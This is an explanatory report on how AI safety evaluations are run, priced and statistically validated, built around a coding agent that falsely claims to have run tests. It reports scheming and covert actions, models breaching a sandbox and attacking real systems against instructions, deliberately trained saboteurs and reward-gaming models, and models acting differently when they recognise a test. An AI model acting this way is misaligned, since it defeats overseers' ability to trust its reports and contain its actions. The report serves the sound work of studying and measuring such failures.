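# Third-Party and In-House Evaluation of AI Safety: Costs, Contracts and the Limits of Measurement

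## Who evaluates AI systems, and what do they produce?

AI safety evaluation tests and studies artificial intelligence systems for features related to harm, such as whether they will help with a cyberattack or deceive their users. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their own models and also let outsiders test them. OpenAI has worked with external testers since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In autumn 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to host outside evaluators within the company. Outside evaluation is still new, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains do.

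A *safety property* is a feature of a model's behaviour, or of the safeguards around it, that affects the risk of harm. An *evaluation* is a test or study that produces evidence about a safety property.

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A customer tells the agent to fix a bug, run the tests and report back. Occasionally, the agent reports that the fix passed the tests when it never ran them. The developer wants to verify, and show others, that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.

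The worry is realistic. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) lists pretending to have completed a task among the most common deceptive failures in everyday use. For the same study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, built test scenarios and counted "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Extra training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Those models are old now, and covert actions are a broader category than false reports of finished work, so the figures don't apply directly to a current coding agent. They do give a sense of scale, since even the lowest rate, 0.3%, is three times the developer's limit of 1 in 1,000.

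### What there is to test

Researchers distinguish a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do without being told to (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that most evaluation so far has measured capabilities. It extends a statistical model from psychological testing to cover propensities, and tries it on four of them, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge). Systems with similar capabilities differed predictably in task performance depending on their propensities.

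False reporting is a tendency, and a capability test can favor the agent that does it more often. Suppose one agent fails at 100 tasks in 1,000 and admits every failure, while another fails at only 10 but hides 4 of them. The second agent is the better programmer, but only the first meets the developer's limit of one hidden failure per 1,000 tasks.

Evaluators study safeguards separately from the model. These include filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that check an agent's logs for signs of trouble. If the agent makes false reports in 5 tasks per 1,000 and a monitor catches nine in ten of them before they reach the customer, customers receive one false report in every 2,000 tasks. Whether the developer has met its limit depends on whether the limit applies to the model alone or to the model with its monitor. Testers therefore often switch safeguards off to measure the model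 on its own. In one set of hacking tests that OpenAI described in August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran OpenAI models with the cyber-misuse filters disabled to measure the models' underlying capability.

Evaluators can also examine a company's practices, such as whether staff rerun the false-report test after each update and who can delay a release when the agent fails it. In November 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, published a study of how fast Anthropic was developing its AI. The study drew on internal data and staff interviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Work of this kind is less common. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessors concentrated on capabilities and increasingly on tendencies, and gave comparatively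 little attention to risk governance or safety culture. They think this is a mistake because a sound model can still do damage in a careless organisation.

### Evaluation, audit and the three parties

An *audit* checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, and may include evaluations. An evaluator of the coding agent measures how often it makes false reports. An auditor starts with the developer's published claim that this rate is below 1 in 1,000, then checks whether staff tested the version customers use, whether they dropped unfavourable runs, and whether the company followed its own written policy.

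Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, from lower ones where the auditor relies on information the company supplies to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet achievable. When they wrote, they believed full auditing of leading AI developers did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level.

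Several kinds of people carry out evaluations and audits. *First-party*, or *in-house*, evaluation is done by the developer's own staff. OpenAI's staff, for example, run internal alignment evaluations to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by gaming the measure of success). *Third-party* evaluation is done by a body outside the developer that controls its own conclusions. In November 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well those internal evaluations capture the behaviour they are meant to capture. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, within limits on what it may publish.

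The term *second party* is less settled. In most industries it means a customer who inspects a supplier, as when a bank tests a coding agent on its own software before signing a contract. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) applies it to testers whom the developer invites, including UK AISI and OpenAI's network of red-teamers (people who attack a system to expose its faults). Third parties are then all other testers, including users, journalists and independent researchers, who need no invitation.

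It seems more useful to classify evaluators by whom their work serves and who decides its conclusions than by whether they were invited, because nearly everyone with deep access was. By that test, UK AISI is a third party as long as it decides its own findings. A second party is an outsider with a stake in the deal, either as a customer of the developer or as its contractor. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, comes close to the contractor's role in its current work at OpenAI. OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

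Some evaluations are hard to classify as either in-house or third-party. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's released models and published the results, as OpenAI reported that August. Each company was an outsider to the models it tested, but it was also a competitor and knew that the other company was testing its models in return.

### Forms of outside work

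Most outside evaluators have worked through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive its output. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. METR then began running the model on its standard suite of software tasks. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire, and its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, so outside evaluators can have only partial control over their own conclusions.

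API access would work quite well for evaluating the coding agent. An evaluator could give the agent thousands of tasks and compare each report with what the agent did. But the evaluator would see only the tasks it had thought to set, in an environment it had built, and would learn nothing about how the agent behaves inside the developer's systems.

Another kind of evaluation uses expert judgement instead of a fixed test. OpenAI asked specialists to work through their own biological scenarios with a model trained to answer any request, and to score how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. These judgements can catch things that a fixed test leaves out, but they are harder for others to repeat.

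When a test is too large for outsiders to run, they can review the developer's method. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried to retrain it into something dangerous in biology or hacking, to find out whether a malicious user could do so. The experiments needed infrastructure that few outside the major labs have. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared its procedure and results with outside assessors and collected their recommendations. It changed the experiments in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest. The assessors avoided the expense of repeating the experiments, but they had to trust OpenAI to report its results accurately.

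Document reviewers are even further removed from the AI system, since they judge whether a written argument holds up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had a version containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways its updated review anticipated.

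In an *embedded assessment*, the evaluators work inside the developer with access to internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Larger arrangements followed. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. Embedded evaluators' access varies widely (Transluce described its own as short of employee-like), but they can at least ask the engineer responsible about anything surprising they find.

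Evaluators also mix these forms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models as part of a wider study of the agents the companies use in their own work.

### Information and assurance

An evaluation can produce information for the developer and *assurance*, or justified confidence, for people outside it. A developer that learns its agent makes false reports in 4 tasks per 1,000, for example, can start fixing the problem. OpenAI wanted both information and assurance from its embedded assessors. It told the public that their access would help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated" and that independent reports would give people a clearer view of how labs manage risk.

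An inexpensive in-house test can provide plenty of information, because the developer's staff know the model, need nobody's permission and can rerun the test the same afternoon. It provides much less assurance, because outsiders would expect a careless developer to report good results just as a careful one would. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complaining that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

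Suppose a customer thinks that half the coding agents on the market meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. Every developer whose agent meets it announces a pass, and so do 80% of those whose agents don't, through weak tests or selective reporting. An announcement should then raise the customer's estimate of the probability that an agent meets the limit from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. If an outside evaluator passes every agent that meets the limit and only 10% of those that don't, a pass should raise the estimate to about 91%. The outside evaluator's pass is stronger evidence because fewer bad agents receive one, even if the evaluator runs the same test that an honest developer runs in-house.

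People want assurance for different reasons. Customers would rather rely on one shared assessment than each conduct their own. Insurers need data to set prices, and some have excluded AI harms from coverage altogether because they lack it. Governments buy AI systems as well as regulate them, and the public bears risks that it can't inspect. Brundage and colleagues add that careful developers have a stake too, because without credible checks, a rival that spends less on safety can make the same claims at lower cost.

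A company could also try to persuade outsiders by publishing all its evidence, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant evidence would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company instead shows this evidence to evaluators, who then publish their reasoning and conclusions. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar partnership with the consultancy, states that the safety of Anthropic's models remains the company's own responsibility.

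In-house results are sometimes credible to outsiders. A developer has little reason to invent bad news, so when OpenAI reported a 13% rate of covert actions in o3, readers could reasonably believe that the problem was at least real. Outside evaluations can also fail to provide assurance. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes use evaluators without naming them and commonly engage them under confidential contracts. Even an informative report may give no assurance to anyone else if the developer keeps it private.

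### Seeing and proving

Hiring an outside evaluator adds *transaction costs* to the cost of the test itself. Economists use this term for the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms, sharing information and enforcing the deal. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues mention drafting agreements, the staff time the visit takes from other work, and the risk that evaluators come across trade secrets. They suggest standard contract templates and a dedicated liaison at the company to reduce these costs.

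Enforcement is also difficult because two parties can both know a fact that neither can prove. Suppose the coding agent tells a customer it has tested a payment system, and the system fails that night. The customer's engineers conclude from the logs that the agent never ran the tests, and the developer's engineers privately agree. Economists would call the false report *observable* because both sides know of it. It is *verifiable* only if one side could prove it to a court or an arbitrator, who can't simply take an engineer's word.

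Proving a rate of false reports is harder than proving a single one. Before an arbitrator could rule on "fewer than 1 task in 1,000", the parties would have to agree on what counts as one task and whether an honest mistake by the agent counts as a false report. They would also need complete logs and a sample of tasks that neither side had picked to suit itself. An outside evaluator with no stake in the dispute can settle some of this in advance by fixing the definitions and keeping a record. Brundage and colleagues list evidence for use in court among the benefits that a developer gets from an audit. A promise that the agent "reports its work honestly" gives an arbitrator very little to rule on. The arbitrator would have much more if the promise were that a named evaluator, following a written procedure on a random sample of tasks, will find false reports below an agreed rate. Even then,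 the arbitrator could verify only the result of the procedure and would have to infer from it how the agent behaved on all the other tasks.

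## What does it cost to measure a safety property?

*Measurement cost* is everything people spend to measure a safety property to a given accuracy. For an AI agent, it includes designing the tasks, running the agent, grading the results and arranging secure access, plus whatever the developer loses while waiting for the results. Some tests also need a comparison group of humans. Most published figures cover only one or two of these parts, usually the computing.

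### Designing the tasks

Each task for the coding agent needs a piece of faulty software, a reliable check on the fix, and a record of what the agent did. *AgentSynth* (2025) puts the labour of building a task at about 17 hours for TheAgentCompany, a set of 175 tasks, and 4.4 hours for OSWorld, whose tasks take at most 15 steps. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimates 30 hours of design work per task for a test of how well models plan machine-learning experiments. If that work cost $119 an hour, the rate the paper uses for its experts' time, each task would cost about $3,600.

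Some of that labour goes into finding faults in the test itself. *APEX-Agents* (2026) drew on 256 experts to turn the work of consultants, bankers and lawyers into tasks. Experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks then redid 96 of them from scratch and found minor problems in the instructions or scoring of about one in ten.

Models can write tasks much more cheaply. According to *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether agents can track what other agents know, generating a candidate task cost $0.74. Automatic checks rejected most candidates, so each task that passed cost $9.70. A developer can reuse the tasks on later models, at least until they leak into training data.

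### Running the agent

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. That figure covers only computing, not the work of creating the benchmarks or building software to run them all. The software was a large engineering project. Before it existed, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week.

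Costs also vary widely around the average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running one agent through GAIA, a benchmark that combines web search with reasoning, costs between $7.80 and $2,829. The cost depends on the model, how much text it may generate, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. More expensive runs don't reliably produce better results. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40% of tasks right, while one that cost $171 got 42%.

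Long tasks cost far more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks, with a limit of three hours per task. Running all the tasks once cost between $285 ($3.71 per task) for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 ($397 per task) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These estimates use list prices and are probably too high, because they ignore the discounts that providers give on repeated text. An agent resends its growing history to the model at every step, so later steps cost more, and the third hour accounted for 51% of all spending.

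Failed tasks cost more than solved ones. GPT-6 Astra used an average of $664 of computing on each task it failed and $101 on each task it solved. This matters for the coding agent because an agent mostly has a reason to give a false report when it has failed, so a test for false reports can't skip the expensive runs. Li and colleagues also found that 92% of the agents' claims to have finished came in runs that never passed the checks. Many of these claims may have been honest mistakes, and the software sent agents back to work after each wrong claim, so a single run could produce dozens. Still, the finding suggests that long, hard tasks are a good place to look for false reports.

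Evaluators can save money by capping how much compute an agent may use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that tests with modest caps understate what models can do, at least on hacking tasks. A capped test of a dangerous capability may therefore make a model seem safer than it is.

### Experts, comparison groups and access

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the same tasks as the models. An average human attempt cost $9,123, compared with $282 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Both figures include computing, and the human figure also includes salary. If each expert made one attempt, the human attempts cost about $219,000 in total.

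Evaluators often economise on measuring how long tasks take people. METR needs these times because it rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had used estimates for the rest. One person who built a task for METR, writing in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, distrusted those estimates. The main evidence for that task was the number of hours a playtester reported, and both the playtester and the contributor earned more when the number was higher.

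The developer's limit of 1 false report in 1,000 tasks is absolute, so testing it requires no comparison group. The developer would need one to claim that its agent is more honest than a human contractor.

People still have to grade the results, and their time will probably make up most of the cost of evaluating long tasks. *GDPval* (2025) had experts compare professional work by models and people, and each comparison took over an hour. Redwood Research estimates that, for tasks of the length at which leading models succeed half the time, a model run costs roughly 3% of what a human would, and that this share hasn't risen as tasks have grown longer. At that rate, if checking a task takes an expert a tenth of the time that doing it would, the check costs about three times as much as the run.

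Secure access is the hardest cost to estimate because the contracts that govern it are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, letting part of an outside team read sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Most of this cost disappears when in-house staff do the evaluation.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the agent's true rate of false reports is 1 in 1,000, so that it just misses the limit. The chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without a false report is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995 tasks, and a worse agent would be less likely to complete that many without a false report. So if the developer runs 2,995 tasks and finds no false reports, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For any small rate *p*, the number of tasks needed is about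 3/*p*.

At an illustrative $2 a run, close to the average for Kapoor and colleagues, 3,000 runs cost $6,000. At $200 a run, enough for about 100 minutes of an expert's time at $119 an hour, they cost $600,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 items. Zero failures on that set shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 701.

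If the agent makes one false report, the developer needs a larger sample, in which an agent at the limit would make at most one false report only 5% of the time. That takes about 4,700 runs. The developer should choose the sample size in advance. If it plans on 3,000 runs but extends the test to 4,700 whenever it finds exactly one false report, an agent at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

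A test that allows no failures can also flag good agents. The *detection rate* is the probability that a test flags an agent that lacks the promised property, and the *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it flags an agent that has it. With 2,995 runs and no failures allowed, the detection rate is 95% for an agent right at the limit. But an agent that makes false reports in only 1 task in 2,000, half the promised limit, has a 78% chance of making at least one in those runs, so its false-alarm rate is 78%. To give that agent an 80% chance of passing without lowering the detection rate, the developer would need about 19,400 runs and would allow up to 12 failures.

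Rejecting a bad agent is much cheaper. If three false reports turn up in the first 300 runs, the developer can stop after spending $600, because an agent with a false-report rate at the limit would produce three or more false reports in 300 runs less than 1% of the time.

### Comparing two versions

Developers often want to know whether a change to the agent has helped. Suppose the old version hid 16% of its failures and the new one hides 10%. In samples of 100 failures each, the developer would expect to see 16 hidden by the old version and 10 by the new one, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

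*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level, a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 10% and 16%, *n* is about 490.

Comparing agents is very expensive when failures are rare. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 runs per agent, because as failures become rarer, the difference between the rates shrinks faster than the random variation. Showing that one agent is better than another can therefore cost much more than showing that either is good enough.

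| What the developer wants to do | Total runs | At $2 a run | At $200 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate below 1 in 1,000, with no failures seen | 3,000 | $6,000 | $600,000 |
| Show the same with one failure seen | 4,700 | $9,400 | $940,000 |
| Show the same, with an 80% chance of passing an agent at 1 in 2,000 | 19,400 | $38,800 | $3.9 million |
| Tell 10% from 16% | 980 | $1,960 | $196,000 |
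| Tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 | 94,000 | $188,000 | $18.8 million |

### Correlated tasks

All of these numbers depend on the tasks being independent. Suppose instead that the developer draws 3,000 tasks from 300 software projects, ten from each. If the agent can't get the tests to run in one project, it may be prone to false reports on all ten tasks there, while in another project it may not be prone to them at all. Ten tasks from one project then give the developer less information than ten tasks from ten different projects.

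Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks in each cluster and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a cluster are. With ten tasks per project and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the developer needs roughly 5,700 runs instead of 3,000. With 25 tasks per project, it needs about 10,200. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation for counts of rare failures, but clustering certainly increases the number of runs needed.

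Repeating the same task has a similar problem. Hugging Face calculates that running everything Kapoor and colleagues ran eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The repeats would show how consistent the agents are on those tasks, but would provide much less information about other tasks. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model. Anthropic took five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four of the prompts had produced at least one bad response. Readers can't use the published numbers to calculate the rate per response, which is more relevant to users.

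The obvious remedy is to write more distinct tasks, which adds to the design cost. If each task takes 17 hours at $25 an hour, 3,000 new tasks would cost nearly $1.3 million. At $9.70 per task, the figure for *EnactToM*, they would cost about $29,000, but tasks from a single automatic generator may resemble one another more than tasks written by many different people.

### Rarer failures, frequent updates and delay

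The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $60 million with expert checking. Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for failures this rare and look for other kinds of evidence.

One option is a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur imagines an expert who, in one sustained attempt, would get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by this expert would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, from a test set where unsafe models fail 1 time in 1,000 and safe ones half as often. An evaluator of the coding agent could similarly give it tasks that might induce it to lie, such as ones whose tests are broken or very slow. But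 someone would have to establish the 90% and 10% figures by trying the method on models already known to be safe or unsafe. The rate of lying on such tasks also isn't the rate that ordinary customers will see.

Updates raise the cost of evaluation because they can require retesting. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. A developer that updates its agent monthly and retests it each time would pay $72,000 a year at $2 a run, or $7.2 million at $200. Checking only that an update hasn't made things worse can cost more than repeating the full test, as the table shows. Outsiders may not know when to retest, since Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice.

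Researchers have found ways to make repeated testing cheaper, but few of them help here. When each test item is a single question and answer, running a small fraction of the items is often enough to rank models correctly, at a hundredth of the cost. The saving is smaller for agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, which reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5, according to Hugging Face. Both methods preserve the ranking of models, but a developer with a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs the rate itself. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves computing by predicting how a run will end and stopping it early. But the coding agent makes its false report at the end of a run, so stopping early would remove the report that the developer wants to count.

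Waiting for results also adds to the cost. Doing 3,000 three-hour runs one after another would take just over a year, but 100 machines could finish them in under four days. Adding experts is harder than adding machines. Checking 3,000 runs at an hour and forty minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or about twelve weeks for ten people working full time. If each week of delay cost the developer $100,000 in profit, the wait would cost about twice as much as the checking.

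### What automated graders save, and what they get wrong

Human checking accounts for most of the difference between $2 and $200 a run, so developers have a strong reason to automate it. An ordinary program can catch some false reports, such as an agent's claim that the tests passed when the log contains no test run. Subtler cases, such as an agent that ran the tests but misdescribed the result, require judgement, and evaluators increasingly use another model for these. Kapoor and colleagues used models to search logs from four of their benchmarks and found agents looking up the answers online and using the wrong credit card to book flights.

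Automated grading can be expensive. Hugging Face reports that for PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce research papers, grading one paper cost $66 with a small model and would have cost about $830 with a larger one. Running the agent on that paper cost $400.

The bigger problem is that graders make mistakes. *Grading the Grader* (2026) points out that a grade mixes the agent's mistakes with the grader's, so a developer that trusts the grade may fix the wrong thing. In *GDPval*, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so part of the disagreement arises because the work is hard to judge.

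*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader's accuracy with two numbers. For the coding agent, *sensitivity* would be the share of false reports the grader catches, and *specificity* the share of honest reports it passes. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and the agent makes 3 false reports in 3,000 tasks. The grader will probably catch all three, but it will also flag about 30 honest reports. The raw score will be about 33 in 3,000, eleven times the true rate.

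An evaluator can correct the score by having humans label a sample of reports and estimating the grader's error rates from it:

true rate ≈ (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. If the specificity is really 99.0% but the evaluator thinks it is 99.1%, the corrected rate doubles to about 2 in 1,000. If the evaluator thinks it is 98.9%, the corrected rate falls below zero. Estimating the specificity precisely enough would take many thousands of human labels, which would use up the money the grader was supposed to save.

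It is usually better to have experts check only the reports that the grader flags. In the example, 33 expert checks at $198 each cost about $6,500, which brings the total with computing to $12,500 instead of $600,000. Jaffe and Sherburn used this method to look for models that had cheated on their tasks. A model flagged suspicious submissions and a person confirmed each one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies the same idea in payment contracts, where a buyer sees a cheap, noisy signal of quality and then decides whether to pay for a closer look.

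Checking the flagged runs removes false alarms but doesn't find the false reports that the grader misses. If the grader catches only half of all false reports, the developer needs 6,000 clean runs instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. Someone has to test the grader on known false reports to measure how many it catches, but a natural sample of 3,000 tasks might contain only three. An evaluator can write more and plant them in the logs, but these may be easier to spot than the agent's own. Extra runs also won't reveal a kind of false report that the grader always misses.

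The grader's error rates may also change from one agent to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that a grader makes the same errors on every model, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better. If a new version of the coding agent writes more convincing reports, for example, the grader may catch fewer of the false ones, and the agent will seem to have improved when it hasn't. To rule this out, the developer would need new human labels for each version.

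## When does a test result fail to show how a model will behave?

A larger sample and a better grader help the developer measure more precisely how often its agent makes false reports in the test. Customers want to know how often it will make them in their own work, and that rate can differ for reasons unrelated to sampling error. If the agent makes false reports in 1 test task in 2,000 but 1 customer task in 100, running 20,000 test tasks instead of 3,000 gives the developer a more precise estimate of the test rate, which is still far below the customer rate. A test is *valid* to the extent that its result tracks the property people use it to judge.

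### Tests that capture the wrong thing

A test can reveal a tendency only if it includes the situations that bring the tendency out. In summer 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had attacked real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic later assessed four such incidents and found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they would risk causing real harm in order to finish the exercise. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no legitimate solution.

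Anthropic then built such a test. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns against taking these as rates for ordinary use, because the automated auditor running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The company also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment.

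The developer of the coding agent would have the same problem. Suppose it tests the agent on projects whose tests are broken, and the agent makes a false report in 20% of them. If 1 customer task in 1,000 involves broken tests, these tasks add only 0.2 false reports per 1,000 tasks. If 1 in 100 does, they add 2 per 1,000, which is enough to exceed the agent's limit. The developer needs data on customers' projects to know how common broken tests are.

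Whether a dangerous model looks dangerous can also depend on the situations in which it is tested. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", in environments that encouraged it to game its score. Charnock and colleagues report that the company's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in this reward-seeking model. Anthropic also tested it in a simplified simulation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hacker-Opus carried out the attack in 38% of runs (error bar about 26% to 52%), while eight of Anthropic's production models never did.

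A test can produce the right evidence but omit it from the summary. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without teaching them to hide it. They ran a light version of the company's pre-release audit on these and two harmless models. On its own, the automated auditor singled out only one saboteur. It almost always flagged sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual transcripts, but its overall summaries left this out, and those two models' average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

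### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it good tools, clear instructions and enough time. If evaluators do this badly, they underestimate the model's capabilities.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case where the length of a test mattered. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods. When it let some staff use the model under monitoring, it soon saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service, while the instructions for its benchmark said to post them publicly. After an hour, the model found a weakness in its *sandbox*, the sealed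 environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly. A half-hour test would have missed the breach, however many times OpenAI repeated it.

Small risks also add up over long runs. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping its instructions in each hour, it has a 3.3% chance of doing so at least once in 34 hours, about the length of the longest run in Anthropic's incidents. An evaluator could work this out from one-hour tests if the hourly risk stayed constant. But OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so short tests probably understate the risk in later hours.

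### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change what it does. A model may be able to tell a test from real use without this ability affecting how it behaves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both whether models could make the distinction and whether they tended to, using four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI lab.

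OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked how often o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. The measurements cover a stage before safety training, when OpenAI was improving the model's capabilities with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful output. On alignment tests, the rate rose from 2% of runs at the start of this stage to 20.6% at the end, although the training itself included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero.

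OpenAI also counted a broader behaviour it calls *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about graders or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test, even in one where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The increase didn't make the model behave better, and in many of the alignment tests misbehaviour stayed at a similarly high rate or rose.

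Suppose the coding agent recognises a share *a* of test tasks as tests and never makes a false report on those. If its rate on all other tasks is *r*, the developer will measure

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*

When *a* is 20.6%, a true rate of 1.26 per 1,000 looks like 1 per 1,000, and the developer could allow for this by setting a slightly stricter limit. When *a* is 90%, the true rate behind the same result is 10 per 1,000. Awareness at o3's stated level would therefore be manageable, but awareness that affects a model's behavior without being stated is the bigger danger.

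A test result may not show how a model will behave if the model knows it is being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated this awareness in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, and that a Mythos model behaved as if it knew it was in a test without any sign of this in its reasoning. OpenAI considers stated metagaming, or reasoning about graders, a poor systematic measure because a model can act on a belief it never writes down. In an OpenAI test that gives a model a reason to falsify a log, stated metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and the release of o3, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to leave its metagaming unstated.

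Researchers also disagree about how much it matters when a model says it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such statements had little effect on the benchmark answers of models with downloadable weights. Aranguri and Bloom found that they made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a security benchmark. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed these statements from a model's reasoning and its covert behaviour increased.

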